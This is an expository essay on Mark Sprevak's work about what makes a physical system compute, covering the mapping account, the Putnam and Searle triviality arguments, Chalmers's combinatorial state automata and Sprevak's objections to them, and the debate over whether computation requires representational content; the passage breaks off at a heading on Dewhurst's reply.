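# Mark Sprevak on What Makes a Physical System Compute

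## The question and the simplest answer to it

Mark Sprevak is a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who works mainly on the mind and the cognitive sciences. In much of this work, he asks what must be true of a physical system, such as a brain or a laptop, for it to compute, and whether this is an objective matter. A 2009 biographical page from the University of Pittsburgh, *Mark Sprevak*, already lists the question of objectivity as part of one of his two major projects.

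Mathematicians treat a computation as something abstract. In the 1930s Alan Turing and other logicians defined idealised machines that follow fixed rules, and one can prove theorems about these machines without specifying what they are made of. A laptop, however, is a physical object. Implementation is the relation that holds between a physical system and an abstract computation when the system carries out that computation. Most people would say that a laptop implements computations and a rock does not, so a theory of implementation should say what the laptop has that the rock lacks. It is not enough that we can describe the laptop in computational terms. Computer models also describe rivers and ecosystems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, and it does not follow that a river computes anything.

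Two systems can both compute and yet compute different things. In an example from *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020), one laptop computes dot products (a way of multiplying two lists of numbers) while another computes Fourier transforms (which split a signal into its frequencies). The puzzle of individuation is what makes a computation the one it is, and so what makes two systems compute the same thing or different things. Sprevak (2010), in *Computation and cognitive science Introduction*, raises it for a harder pair, an electronic PC and a human brain. Individuation is closely related to implementation, since a theory of when a system implements a computation will usually also specify which computation it is. But the two topics are distinct, and *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* (2022) criticises the literature for often mixing claims about one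 with claims about the other.

### What a theory of implementation has to do

Cognitive science explains seeing, reasoning and speaking by computations that the brain implements, and it has done so for decades without any agreed theory of what implementing is. Why ask for one now? Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, takes the worry seriously and answers it with three demands that a theory ought to meet. (The Chalmers of the title is David Chalmers, a philosopher who had proposed the most developed theory to date.)

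One demand on a theory of implementation is clarity. A science may use an unexplained notion for a while to build models, but it should eventually explain the notions at its foundations. The demand is also metaphysical. A complete list of the universe's basic ingredients may have to include the particles and forces of physics, but it should not have to include implementation. Sprevak reasons that if implementation is real, it must consist in something else, and a theory should say what that is.

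A theory must also block the triviality arguments, which try to show that, on a given account of implementation, almost every physical system implements almost every computation. If they succeed, saying that the brain implements some computation doesn't distinguish it from a brick.

The last demand is for naturalistic foundations. Cognitive science aims to explain the mind in terms that do not presuppose minds. If a brain implemented a computation only because somebody took an interest in it or chose to regard it in a certain way, a computational explanation of mental life would itself depend on mental life. Sprevak defines realism about computation as the claim that implementation can be explained in non-mental terms, with no mention of beliefs, interests or attitudes. Anti-realism is the claim that the explanation has to mention them. Cognitive science needs realism to achieve its aim,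 and Sprevak thinks it far from obvious that realism is true. But somebody who only wants to explain why a pocket calculator shows the right answer can probably accept anti-realism, because that explanation is not meant to account for minds.

### The mapping account

When pressed to say what implementation is, scientists tend to answer that the physical system mirrors the computation. Sprevak calls this the Standard Position and considers it almost certainly right in many respects. It is more often called the mapping account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to papers from the 1960s by Hilary Putnam, who later challenged it.

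The account is easiest to state for a finite state automaton. This is a formal machine with a finite list of states, which have no inner structure, and rules for moving between them. Leave inputs and outputs aside for the moment. A physical system P then implements an automaton M if there is a mapping f from physical states of P to formal states of M that meets a condition on transitions:

- whenever P is in a physical state p, and the rules of M lead from f(p) to a formal state Q, P goes on into some physical state q for which f(q) = Q.

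For an automaton with inputs and outputs, the mapping must also pair inputs and outputs, and the condition then applies to each step from a state and an input to a new state and an output.

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and two rules: from A go to B, and from B go to A. If it starts in A, it runs A, B, A, B. Suppose also that a small circuit's voltage switches between low and high at every tick. If we pair low with A and high with B, the circuit goes from low to high, as the rule for A requires, and from high to low, as the rule for B requires. The condition holds, so the circuit implements the machine.

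In the example, "low" covers a range of voltages, and an enormous number of arrangements of electrons can produce each voltage. Physical systems have far more states than automata do, so the mapping account has to let us group many physical states together before we pair them with a formal one. *Computation in Context* (2024) includes this step in its definition, which requires a grouping of microphysical states into types and then a function from those types to the states of the model.

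The mapping account does well on clarity, because it explains implementation in terms of a structure-preserving mapping. This notion is already used elsewhere, for instance in the theory of measurement, where the numbers assigned to lengths or weights preserve their order. The account does equally well on naturalistic foundations. Whether a suitable mapping exists doesn't depend on anyone noticing it, finding it useful or thinking it natural, so, as Sprevak observes, the account makes implementation a purely objective matter.

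### Searle's wall

John Searle presented the difficulty in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He argued that a wall is running the word processor Wordstar, "because there is some pattern of molecule movements" in it with the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

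Sprevak illustrates the reasoning with Microsoft Word. Many things change inside a desktop computer at once, including its electrical activity, heat, vibration and slight gravitational activity. The mapping account says that the computer runs Word because its electrical activity has the right structure. A machine made of brass wheels with the same structure would run Word too, because the material doesn't matter. But a brick wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so at least one pattern of activity in it almost certainly has that structure, in which case the mapping account implies that the wall is also running Word.

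Searle traced the wall result to how we classify things as computers. We class something as a carburettor by its physical effects, which limits what it can be made of, but we class something as a computer by assigning 0s and 1s to its states. For Searle, such an assignment always depends on an observer. This is a strong form of anti-realism about computation. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the wall result, but he thought the dependence on an observer would remain.

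The wall is not a strong argument by itself. Searle doesn't identify a pattern in it with the structure of a word processor. A sceptic can fairly say that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that one exists, and that the argument relies heavily on the words "almost certain". The argument also depends on the wall's size, so one might hope to keep a respectable notion of implementation for smaller or simpler things. Sprevak raises both complaints and holds that Putnam's argument removes them.

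### Putnam's rock

Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary open system implements every finite state automaton without inputs and outputs. He presented the argument as a proof. An open system is one that isn't shielded from its surroundings, which includes nearly everything we care about. We can take a rock as the system and a two-state machine that runs A, B, A, B as the automaton.

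A complete description of the rock at an instant gives the values of all its physical parameters. Each such description can be represented as a point in a space that physicists call phase space. Even though the rock looks still, it traces a path through this space over time, because its atoms vibrate and decay and outside forces act on it.

Putnam then argues that the path never crosses itself, because the rock is exposed to natural clocks, sources of gravitational and electromagnetic signals that keep changing, which prevent it from ever returning to exactly the same microphysical state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, remarks that signals from several sources might cancel out and the rock might repeat itself. But he grants the premise, since it would be bad enough if every system that does not repeat itself implemented every automaton.

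Next, we choose a stretch of time and divide it into four intervals. The part of the path that the rock covers in the first interval is a region of phase space, r1, and the parts it covers in the other three are r2, r3 and r4. Because the path never returns to an earlier point, no two of these regions overlap. Without that premise, one microphysical state could lie in both r1 and r2, and the mapping would have to pair it with both A and B.

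The rock therefore passes from r1 to r2 to r3 to r4. We can also define a physical state "r1 or r3", which the rock is in whenever it is in either of those regions, and a second state "r2 or r4", defined the same way. Over the same period, the rock goes back and forth between these two states.

| Interval | Region the rock is in | Wider state the rock is in | Formal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | r1 or r3 | A |
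| 2 | r2 | r2 or r4 | B |
| 3 | r3 | r1 or r3 | A |
| 4 | r4 | r2 or r4 | B |

If we pair "r1 or r3" with A and "r2 or r4" with B, the physical transitions match the formal ones throughout. The rock therefore implements the automaton, according to the mapping account.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs, however complex it is and however many steps its run has. Putnam's original example uses seven one-minute intervals, from 12:00 to 12:07, and a run of seven states. For any other such automaton, we write out its run, divide the rock's path through phase space into as many regions as the run has steps, and join with "or" all the regions that correspond to the same formal state. This gives the mapping explicitly, whereas Searle only said that one must exist. The object's size doesn't matter either, since a pebble has a path through phase space just as a wall does.

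### The objection to "or" states

Most people who meet this argument for the first time feel that Putnam cheats when he uses the word "or". They accept that the rock is in r1 and later in r3, but they say that "r1 or r3" is not a state of anything, only two unrelated conditions that Putnam has combined and named.

Yet legitimate physical states can be "or" states too. A rock can have the same net thermal energy in countless microscopic arrangements, so to say that it has that energy is to say that it is in one or another of them. Sprevak points out that many states of an electronic PC likewise amount to one electrical signal or another, in different components at different places in the machine. The low voltage of the little circuit was also an "or" state. Ruling out such states would stop the rock from counting as a computer, but it would also rule out every laptop.

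So the objector needs a rule that separates legitimate "or" states from illegitimate ones. Chalmers doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states can provide this rule, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two proposals. Peter Godfrey-Smith's is that the physical states we group together must resemble one another. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's is that we must learn no more about the course of the computation from the exact physical state than from the formal state. The rock fails this second test badly, because anyone who learns that it is in r3 and not r1 learns how far the run has got. Both proposals are serious, but they add to the mapping account, which required only that a mapping exist.

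The same is true of Jack Copeland's complaint, also recorded in the encyclopedia, that Putnam starts from the computation and then divides up the rock to fit it, so whoever builds the mapping does all the work. The complaint is accurate, but the account doesn't require the steps to happen in any particular order. Sprevak concludes that implementation must involve more than mirroring, and few now disagree. Chalmers's additions to the account start from the fact that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done had things gone a little differently.

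These results are a serious problem for the unamended mapping account. Some philosophers have held that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind, and on the mapping account walls would then have minds. Cognitive scientists could not explain why people see depth or understand sentences by the computations in their brains if any other object of that size implements the same ones. Computer scientists also need to be able to say that one device is more powerful than another, or one method faster, and the account undermines those comparisons. It also fails to distinguish the two laptops, just as it fails to distinguish the laptop from the rock, because each computes, on some mapping, what the other computes.

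### Representational content

Some of the conditions that philosophers have added to the mapping account concern representational content, which is what a state is about or refers to. Dewhurst quotes Sprevak as requiring only "a basic notion of aboutness or reference", with no need for a thinking agent. On a semantic account of computation, content helps to determine whether a system computes or what it computes. Shagrir defends a semantic account in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, on which laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks have none and do not compute. Non-semantic accounts explain computation without content, in terms of causes or, in Piccinini's case, how a mechanism handles the items it works on. Sprevak supports a semantic account, which carries a risk for anyone who wants realism about computation. If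 states are about things only because observers interpret them that way, then the explanation of computation depends on minds again, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that triviality can also return.

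## Chalmers's repair and Sprevak's three objections

Putnam's construction does not ensure that his rock would still have matched the automaton if one more photon had struck it or the Sun had been a centimetre further away. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) gives an account of implementation that addresses this weakness. It keeps the mapping but requires the system's causal structure, not just its actual history, to mirror the computation. Chalmers wrote the paper in 1993 and found by 1996 that the first version of this repair was too weak. Sprevak sets out the full account as three additions to the mapping account.

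### Reliable transitions

The mapping account specifies what must follow whenever the system is in a given physical state, and Chalmers takes "whenever" to cover what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. The transitions must be reliable enough that a stray photon doesn't disrupt them. Every rule of the automaton also needs a physical counterpart, including the rules that a particular run never uses. For example, an adding machine must give the right answers to the sums we type in, and it must also be true that it would have answered others correctly.

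Putnam's rock isn't reliable in this way, and his mapping leaves out any automaton states that don't come up in the run.

In the 1993 paper, Chalmers held that reliability "does all the work" against triviality, and Sprevak notes that many philosophers thought the same at the time. But in 1996 Chalmers proved that any system with a clock and a dial still implements every finite state automaton that has no inputs. A clock is any part that reliably runs through a sequence of states. A dial is a part that has many possible states and stays in whichever one it is put in.

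Suppose an automaton has three states and the rules "from A go to B", "from B go to A" and "from C go to A". If it starts in A, it never reaches C. We pair the steps of the run that starts in A with the ticks of the clock while the dial is at 1. Since that run leaves out C, we then pair the steps of the run that starts in C with the ticks while the dial is at 2.

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
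|---|---|---|
| Tick 1 | A | C |
| Tick 2 | B | A |
| Tick 3 | A | B |
| Tick 4 | B | A |

Each formal state now corresponds to a long "or" state. The system counts as being in B, for example, if the dial is at 1 and the clock at tick 2 or 4, or if the dial is at 2 and the clock at tick 3. Wherever the system starts in the table, the clock carries it down the column to the state that the rules require. This is true of the column the system never enters as well, because the clock would have run in the same way with the dial at 2. (Chalmers assumes that the clock never runs out, so that the last row has a successor.)

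Nearly all objects have these two parts. Radioactive decay may provide a clock, and a mark on a rock can serve as a dial. If an object lacks either part, we can put a wristwatch inside it.

Chalmers attributes this result to the use of automata without inputs. Each state of such an automaton has only one successor, so a run can never branch. A videotape of a person's life also goes through a fixed series of states. But the person would have acted differently if the world had gone differently, and an automaton without inputs can't represent that.

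### Inputs and outputs

The second addition therefore brings in inputs and outputs, and Sprevak distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of it. The weak reading requires only that some mapping pairs physical events at the edge of the system with the formal inputs and outputs. This blocks almost nothing, because a thin layer around a rock is itself an open physical system with its own path through phase space, and we can divide up that path as Putnam divides up the rock's.

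On the strong reading, the inputs and outputs must also be of the right physical kind. A word processor must take key presses and produce text. A brick wall does neither, and no mapping can change that, so on this reading Searle's wall does not run Word.

It doesn't settle what goes on between input and output. Chalmers compares two automata that take in numbers. One always outputs zero. The other does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. The two are indistinguishable from the outside. Yet a machine that simply outputs zero also implements the prime-tester if we add a dial and a device that records past inputs, such as a tape recorder. The recorder is in a different physical state for every sequence of inputs, so we can pair each of its states with whatever state the prime-tester would have reached after those inputs.

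Cognitive scientists can't accept this, because they often agree about what people do in response to a stimulus but disagree about the process in between. On this account, any process with the right inputs and outputs is as good as any other once somebody attaches a recorder. Putnam had likewise concluded that a theory that explains minds by the automata they implement would collapse into behaviourism, the view that only dispositions to behave matter.

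### A machine with parts

Chalmers's third addition replaces the finite state automaton with a combinatorial state automaton. The states of a finite state automaton have no inner structure, whereas brains and computers have many parts that affect one another. A combinatorial state automaton's overall state is a list of sub-states [S1, S2, ..., Sn], and each place in the list has its own rule that determines its next sub-state from the current list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton if we can break its internal states down into a matching list, such that the transitions are reliable and each place corresponds to an independent element of the system. Chalmers stipulates that each element should occupy its own physical region, though he allows that there may be other ways to secure independence.

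The account still lets every object compute something, because anything implements an automaton with a single state. A desktop computer also implements a text editor, a clock program and many smaller computations at once. Chalmers accepts both results, because triviality is a threat only if every system implements every computation. To show that they don't, he considers an automaton with 1,000 places in its list and ten possible sub-states for each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and each must lead to the right one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible successors. An arbitrary set of physical states has practically no chance of satisfying all these conditions.

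This calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because Putnam chooses his physical states to fit rather than picking them at random. A finite state automaton with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states and no inputs would pass the same test of improbability, yet a clock and a dial are enough to implement it.

Chalmers's better argument is about recombination. Suppose that each of three parts keeps its own record of past inputs, and we map these records onto the sub-states of a three-place automaton. What the first part does next depends only on its own record and the new input. But the automaton's rules will usually make the first sub-state depend on the other two as well, so if we combine the same first part with different second and third parts, the mapping gives the wrong result. To avoid this, each part would have to record the previous state of all three. The records would then triple in length at every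 step, making them about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after 100 steps, so the system would soon be larger than the known universe.

So false implementations of this kind are logically possible, but Chalmers thinks they are physically impossible. He would still like to exclude them, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, but he leaves the details open.

### Solving the same task and working the same way

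The *Journal of Cognitive Science* published Chalmers's 1993 paper in 2012 and devoted a special issue to commentaries on it. Chalmers added a footnote, said he was still largely sympathetic to the paper's views, and saved his further thoughts for a reply, *The Varieties of Computation*. Sprevak considers Chalmers's account the best attempt so far to meet the demands for clarity, non-triviality and naturalistic foundations together, but he raises three objections to it. Chalmers's earlier papers contain a lot of material relevant to two of them.

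Sprevak first objects that the account isn't general enough. Chalmers defines implementation for one kind of machine, so he has to translate the others into it. This looks easy for a Turing machine, which has a tape of squares, each with a symbol on it, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time and has its own state. Chalmers puts the head's state in one place in the list and gives each square its own place, which holds the square's symbol and a flag showing whether the head is there. A physical system implements the Turing machine if it implements the translation.

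Sprevak grants that the translation solves the same task as the original, meaning that it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. But a theory of implementation needs the translation to work in the same way, which is a much stronger claim. The zero-outputter and the prime-tester, for example, are different machines that solve the same task. Explaining what it takes to implement one machine doesn't explain what it takes to implement a different machine that gives the same answers.

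The translation loses the separation of data from control. In a Turing machine, the tape holds the data and the head controls what happens to them. Engineers trade one off against the other, since a machine with a very simple head can make up for it with richer information on its tape. They also expect the two to correspond to different pieces of hardware, such as a processor and a memory bank. In the translation, head and tape are entries in one long list, and a physical system need not realise them differently.

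We could repair this by labelling some entries "data" and others "control". But a Turing machine also has to reach its data step by step. To get from square 1 to a symbol on square 15,000, its head must pass over every square in between, whereas in a combinatorial state automaton any entry can affect any other immediately. Chalmers partly answers this. His translation takes its rules from the Turing machine's, so the flag moves one square at a time. In 1996 he added that where a sub-state depends on only a few neighbours, we can require the physical system to have the same local dependencies, which would rule out a system that jumped straight to square 15,000.

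Sprevak replies that this kind of repair puts the restriction in the wrong place. A Turing machine moves step by step because of its fixed architecture, whatever its rules are, but in the translation this is only one more feature of the rules. We could add another label to mark the difference, and then more labels for what counts as a single operation and for when input may arrive, but by then we would have rebuilt the Turing machine inside the other formalism. The labels would also be wrong for quantum computers or for the lambda calculus, which has no tape or head.

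Sprevak doesn't specify what kind of physical difference must correspond to a formal one. He suggests that a Turing machine's head and tape should be different types of physical component. But a PC that simulates a Turing machine can store both in the same memory chips, and he allows that a PC may implement a Turing machine, among other things. So the required difference must be looser than separate hardware. The objection still applies to Chalmers's original translation, which imposes no difference of any kind between data and control.

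The models cognitive scientists use are even further from Chalmers's automata. A combinatorial state automaton moves in discrete steps, and each of its parts can take only a finite number of values. In MOSAIC, Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato's 1998 model of how the brain controls movement, outputs depend continuously on inputs, and differential equations describe the model best. Its modules run without a common clock, and comparing errors is one of its basic operations.

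Chalmers could reply that a fine-grained enough automaton will capture whatever matters in a brain that runs MOSAIC, since biological parts can't depend on infinite precision. Sprevak agrees that the automaton description and the MOSAIC description may both be true of the same brain. But that doesn't mean they convey the same information, just as descriptions of a cat in quantum mechanics and in molecular biology don't.

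How much this matters depends on what the account is for. Chalmers mainly wants to show that some computation captures the causal organisation on which a mind depends, and for that it may be enough that every brain satisfies some suitable description of the kind he proposes. But he also claimed that his theory provides a basis for a general theory of implementation, and Sprevak's examples count heavily against that claim.

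In *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, Brown (2012) reaches a similar verdict by a different argument. Brown argues that these automata don't represent algorithms clearly and are too powerful, because they can perform any computation in a single step. Each rule can be any function of the whole list, however complicated, so a rule can take the automaton directly from a problem to its solution and leave out the method.

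One way out is to do without a master formalism. According to *Computational Implementation* (2016), a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, meaning that the system reliably moves between computational states as the model's instructions specify. Turing machines and MOSAIC could then each have their own implementation conditions, with no translation between them. But such a theory still has to explain why "Turing machine" does not accurately describe a rock.

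### What the mapping is

Sprevak's second objection is that implementation would depend on minds if the mapping between physical and formal states turned out to depend on them.

A defender might say that the mapping is an internal relation, one that holds as soon as the things it relates exist, as one hill is taller than another simply because of their heights. The mapping would then add nothing to the world beyond the physical system and the automaton. Sprevak answers that nobody has shown the mapping to be internal. If it is, the automaton must exist as well as the physical system, and the automaton is an abstract mathematical object. Philosophers of mathematics have long disputed whether such objects exist, and perhaps we should not have to take sides in that dispute to explain what makes a laptop compute.

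The obvious response is that everyone has this problem, because physicists also relate numbers to things when they measure them. Sprevak replies that Chalmers keeps representational content out of his account because it is poorly understood and needs a foundation of its own. If a general worry like that is enough to exclude representation, a general worry about mappings should count too.

This objection shows that Chalmers applies a stricter standard to representation than to mappings. But it doesn't show that mappings depend on minds, and it would also apply to any rival account that adds something to a mapping. It is the least damaging of Sprevak's objections.

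### Independent parts

Sprevak's third objection is that the triviality problem also arises for combinatorial state automata. Each list of sub-states can be turned into a single number. We number the sub-states, raise the first prime to the power of the first sub-state, the second prime to the power of the second, and so on, and multiply the results. The list [1, 2] becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18, and the list [2, 1] becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12. No two lists give the same number, because a whole number can be factored into primes in only one way. We can therefore replace every list with its number and obtain a finite state automaton that goes through the same states in the same order. Chalmers concedes that finite state automata are trivial to implement, so Sprevak asks why writing their states as lists should help.

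Chalmers himself showed in 1996 that without a condition of independence, anything that implements the single-number version also implements the list version. We can define "the first sub-state is 1" as being in any of the physical states we have paired with [1, 1], [1, 2], [1, 3] and so on. The parts in the list would then be only "or" states of the whole system. So the defence against triviality depends on requiring the parts to be independent. Sprevak considers this requirement the most important element of the account and regrets that it is so hard to spell out. Independence can't mean that we treat the parts as independent, since implementation would then depend on our attitudes.

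Sprevak argues that sub-states need not occupy distinct regions of space, although this would be an objective criterion. A system could store two sub-states as signals of different frequencies in the same place, just as AM radio stations share the same air. Early computers stored data as pulses that travelled one after another through a tube of mercury, distinguished only by their timing. In an ordinary PC, data can move from one part of the memory to another without affecting the computation.

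Chalmers raised the last kind of case himself. He suggested that such a PC implements a more complex automaton region by region, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this automaton to the simpler one. It is less clear how this would work for the frequencies. But Chalmers claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for implementation, so these examples show that the account is incomplete rather than false.

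Sprevak also argues that distinct regions are not sufficient, which would be a more serious problem. We can divide a rock into neighbouring regions and apply Putnam's construction to each, since each is an open physical system. On the weak reading, whatever happens at the borders counts as the regions' inputs and outputs to one another. For example, an automaton might have a list of two sub-states that swap values at every step. If it starts in [0, 1], it goes to [1, 0] and then back. We divide the path of the rock's left half into l1 to l4 and that of its right half into r1 to r4, and pair them as follows.

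| Step | Left half | Sub-state | Right half | Sub-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l1 | 0 | r1 | 1 |
| 2 | l2 | 1 | r2 | 0 |
| 3 | l3 | 0 | r3 | 1 |
| 4 | l4 | 1 | r4 | 0 |

The two halves appear to exchange values at every step, though neither is doing anything of the kind.

So far, the construction covers only what the rock actually did. Suppose the left half had been in l1 while the right half was in r2. Both sub-states would have been 0, and the rules would require the left half to have the value 0 at the next step. But if it goes from l1 to l2 as before, its next value is 1. To follow the rules in this case, the left half would have to respond to the state of the right half. Sprevak writes that extending the result to unrealised cases is "not hard" but doesn't do it, and Chalmers's argument from recombination suggests that it is very hard. Each region would have to register the states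 of all the others at every step, and the system would soon have to be larger than the universe.

Appealing to the minute traces that neighbouring parts of a rock always leave on one another would not help, because a single photon could upset a mapping that relied on such fine differences, and the mapping would then fail the test of reliability. As it stands, Sprevak's construction shows that a system can have separate regions without any real exchange between its parts, but not that an ordinary rock meets all of Chalmers's conditions at once.

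Brown supports the charge differently, suggesting that finite combinatorial state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very like the ones Chalmers designed combinatorial state automata to avoid. This would matter to Chalmers, who relies on automata without inputs to describe people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. He holds that these people may have minds because of the structure inside their brains, even if that structure has no inputs or outputs.

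Sprevak thinks the requirement of independent parts is correct but that it is hard to say what independence is. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, proposes criteria based on information. At the end of the 2012 paper, Sprevak suggests that the requirement should constrain what the physical features represent. Two frequencies in the same place could then presumably count as separate parts because they stand for different things, while two halves of a rock that stand for nothing would not. Sprevak believes this constraint can be strict enough to exclude the rock and flexible enough to admit the radio signals, but says it raises further challenges, which he leaves for elsewhere.

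Chalmers had already argued against any such proposal. Turing defined his machines without reference to meaning, and engineers make a computer run a program by arranging its causes and effects. We could also write down a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules. No sensible interpretation would fit it, but a theory of implementation should still specify what it takes to build one.

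## Sprevak's case that computation requires representation

Sprevak's 2012 suggestion that independent parts may differ in what they represent draws on his earlier view that a physical process counts as a computation only if it has representational content. He defended this view in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation* (2010). He calls it the received view because he takes most philosophers and scientists who study computation to hold it.

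Sprevak requires only minimal content, which a voltage has if it stands for the number 1. This may weaken Chalmers's objection involving Turing machines with random rules, because a mark on such a machine's tape can still stand for a 0 or a 1.

Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View* explains that Sprevak's claim concerns how computations are individuated, not their causal dynamics. Voltages drive a computer's physical process, and content helps determine which computation that process is. Sprevak can therefore accept the premise of an obvious objection, that content has no causal role in a computer because a transistor switches in response to the voltage applied to it, whatever that voltage stands for.

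Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) notes that some philosophers use content to settle whether something computes but not what it computes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, wrote that there is "no computation without representation" but sorted computations by their syntax, the form of their symbols. The received view is about whether something computes, while Sprevak's arguments are mostly about what it computes. Much of the dispute depends on the further premise he needs to get from his arguments to the received view, that whatever computes must compute some particular function.

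### Egan and Piccinini

Sprevak's main target is Frances Egan, whose paper came just before his in the same journal issue. Egan (2010), in *Computational models*, argues that representational content is only a gloss on the computational account of a cognitive process. She defines a gloss in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her later book, as an informal description that serves some purpose of the theorist.

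Egan's account does include one kind of content. One mechanism in early vision takes in light intensities at points in an image and outputs the rate at which the intensity changes. To explain it, a theorist specifies the mathematical function it computes and pairs its physical states with the numbers that are the function's inputs and outputs. Egan calls these numbers mathematical content, and they are part of the theory. The further claim that the output represents the edge of a table is a gloss on the theory. Descriptions of what a fly-detecting state in a frog's brain represents are also glosses. A theorist may read the state as meaning fly, food or small dark moving thing, depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how it catches prey.

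Piccinini rejects even the mathematical kind as a condition on computing. On his mechanistic account, a computing mechanism consists of digits and processors. A digit is a discrete physical unit, such as a voltage in a certain range. A processor takes in strings of digits and produces further digits according to a rule. Two units are digits of the same type if every processor treats them alike. Piccinini grants in *Computation without Representation* that people may assign meanings to computations, but denies that these meanings help to individuate the computations. Dewhurst defends this account and recasts Sprevak's arguments against Egan as three objections to it.

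### Clerks, marbles and chess

The first argument appeals to familiar cases. Turing modelled his machines on a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper by following rules without insight. The clerk turns some representations into others. The signals in an electronic computer likewise represent 0s and 1s, as well as the text or pictures it is processing. Sprevak admits that such cases are "far from conclusive", but thinks we should keep them in mind when we judge whether something computes.

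Dewhurst replies that fit with familiar cases is only one of six criteria that Piccinini sets for an account of computation. Even if every actual computer has states with content, this doesn't show that computers need such states to compute. The reply seems right, and the choice of examples strengthens it. People employ clerks and build computers to get answers about something, so we should expect these systems' states to have content whether or not computation requires it.

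In the second argument, Sprevak considers two machines that do the same calculation, one with electrical signals and the other with marbles. Their inputs and outputs have nothing physical in common that would explain why we say they compute the same function. Sprevak argues that we say this because a certain signal in one machine and a certain group of marbles in the other stand for the same number.

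Dewhurst answers that two machines perform the same computation if their digits and processors have the same structure, whatever their inputs and outputs stand for. He accepts that two machines might then give the same answers to the same questions and still perform different computations.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of sameness. Two adding machines may use different methods, and Sprevak himself distinguishes solving the same task from working in the same way in his 2012 paper. It is natural to appeal to content when saying that both machines add, and to similar internal structure when saying that they add by the same method. Dewhurst's account covers sameness of method and treats sameness of task as a fact about how we interpret the machines, while Sprevak wants a theory of computation to cover both.

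Sprevak also describes two machines that are identical except that one plays chess and the other predicts the stock market. We are inclined to say that they compute different functions, but also that in some sense they do the same thing with their inputs and outputs. Sprevak holds that content explains both judgements. The machines differ because one's states are about chess and the other's are about the stock market, and they are alike because we could easily interpret both as computing the same function.

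Dewhurst thinks the first judgement is about what the states represent, and only the second is about computation. He also poses a dilemma for Sprevak. A machine that receives chess moves presumably has different input devices from one that receives share prices. If these devices are part of the computing mechanism, the two mechanisms differ. If they aren't, the difference between chess and shares lies outside the computation.

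Sprevak's explanation of the likeness is also weaker than his explanation of the difference. If each state must stand for a different item, the two machines can share an interpretation whenever their input-output patterns have the same form. We can then describe the likeness by that form alone, without mentioning what the states are about. So the example supports a role for content only if we already think that it makes a computational difference whether the states are about chess or share prices, which a mechanist denies.

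### AND or OR

The third argument is about logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build digital computers. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An OR gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. Sprevak describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise, and asks which of the two gates it is.

| Input a | Input b | Output | If 5 V stands for 1 | If 5 V stands for 0 |
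|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table of an AND gate, and the fifth is the truth table of an OR gate with its rows in a different order. We tend to call the circuit an AND gate because engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but nothing in the circuit requires this. Sprevak concludes that we need at least minimal representational content to determine which function the circuit computes.

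The case extends beyond AND and OR. Of the sixteen possible gates with two inputs and one output, twelve turn into a different gate when we swap the roles of the voltages, as Fresco and Miłkowski note in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*. The other four only pass on one of their inputs or reverse it.

The ambiguity also affects arithmetic. We can illustrate this with a pair of gates that Shagrir introduced in 2001 and Dewhurst (2016) discusses in *Individuation without representation*, though the illustration is not Sprevak's. Both gates receive the same two inputs. The first outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, and the second outputs a high voltage if exactly one is. We read the two outputs together as a binary number, with the first gate giving the twos and the second the units.

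| Input a | Input b | First gate | Second gate | If high stands for 1 | If high stands for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 3 |
| low | high | low | high | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 2 |
| high | low | low | high | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 2 |
| high | high | high | low | 1 and 1 give 2 | 0 and 0 give 1 |

If high stands for 1, the device is a half-adder, a standard circuit that computes a + b. If high stands for 0, the same device computes a + b + 1. Changing what high stands for turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. This changes the sum of the two inputs from s to 2 − s and the two-digit binary output from s to 3 − s, so the new output is one more than the new sum. We could learn which function the device computes from a manufacturer's data sheet, but only if it specified what a high voltage stands for, which is the kind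 of fact Sprevak says we need.

### Dewhurst's reply

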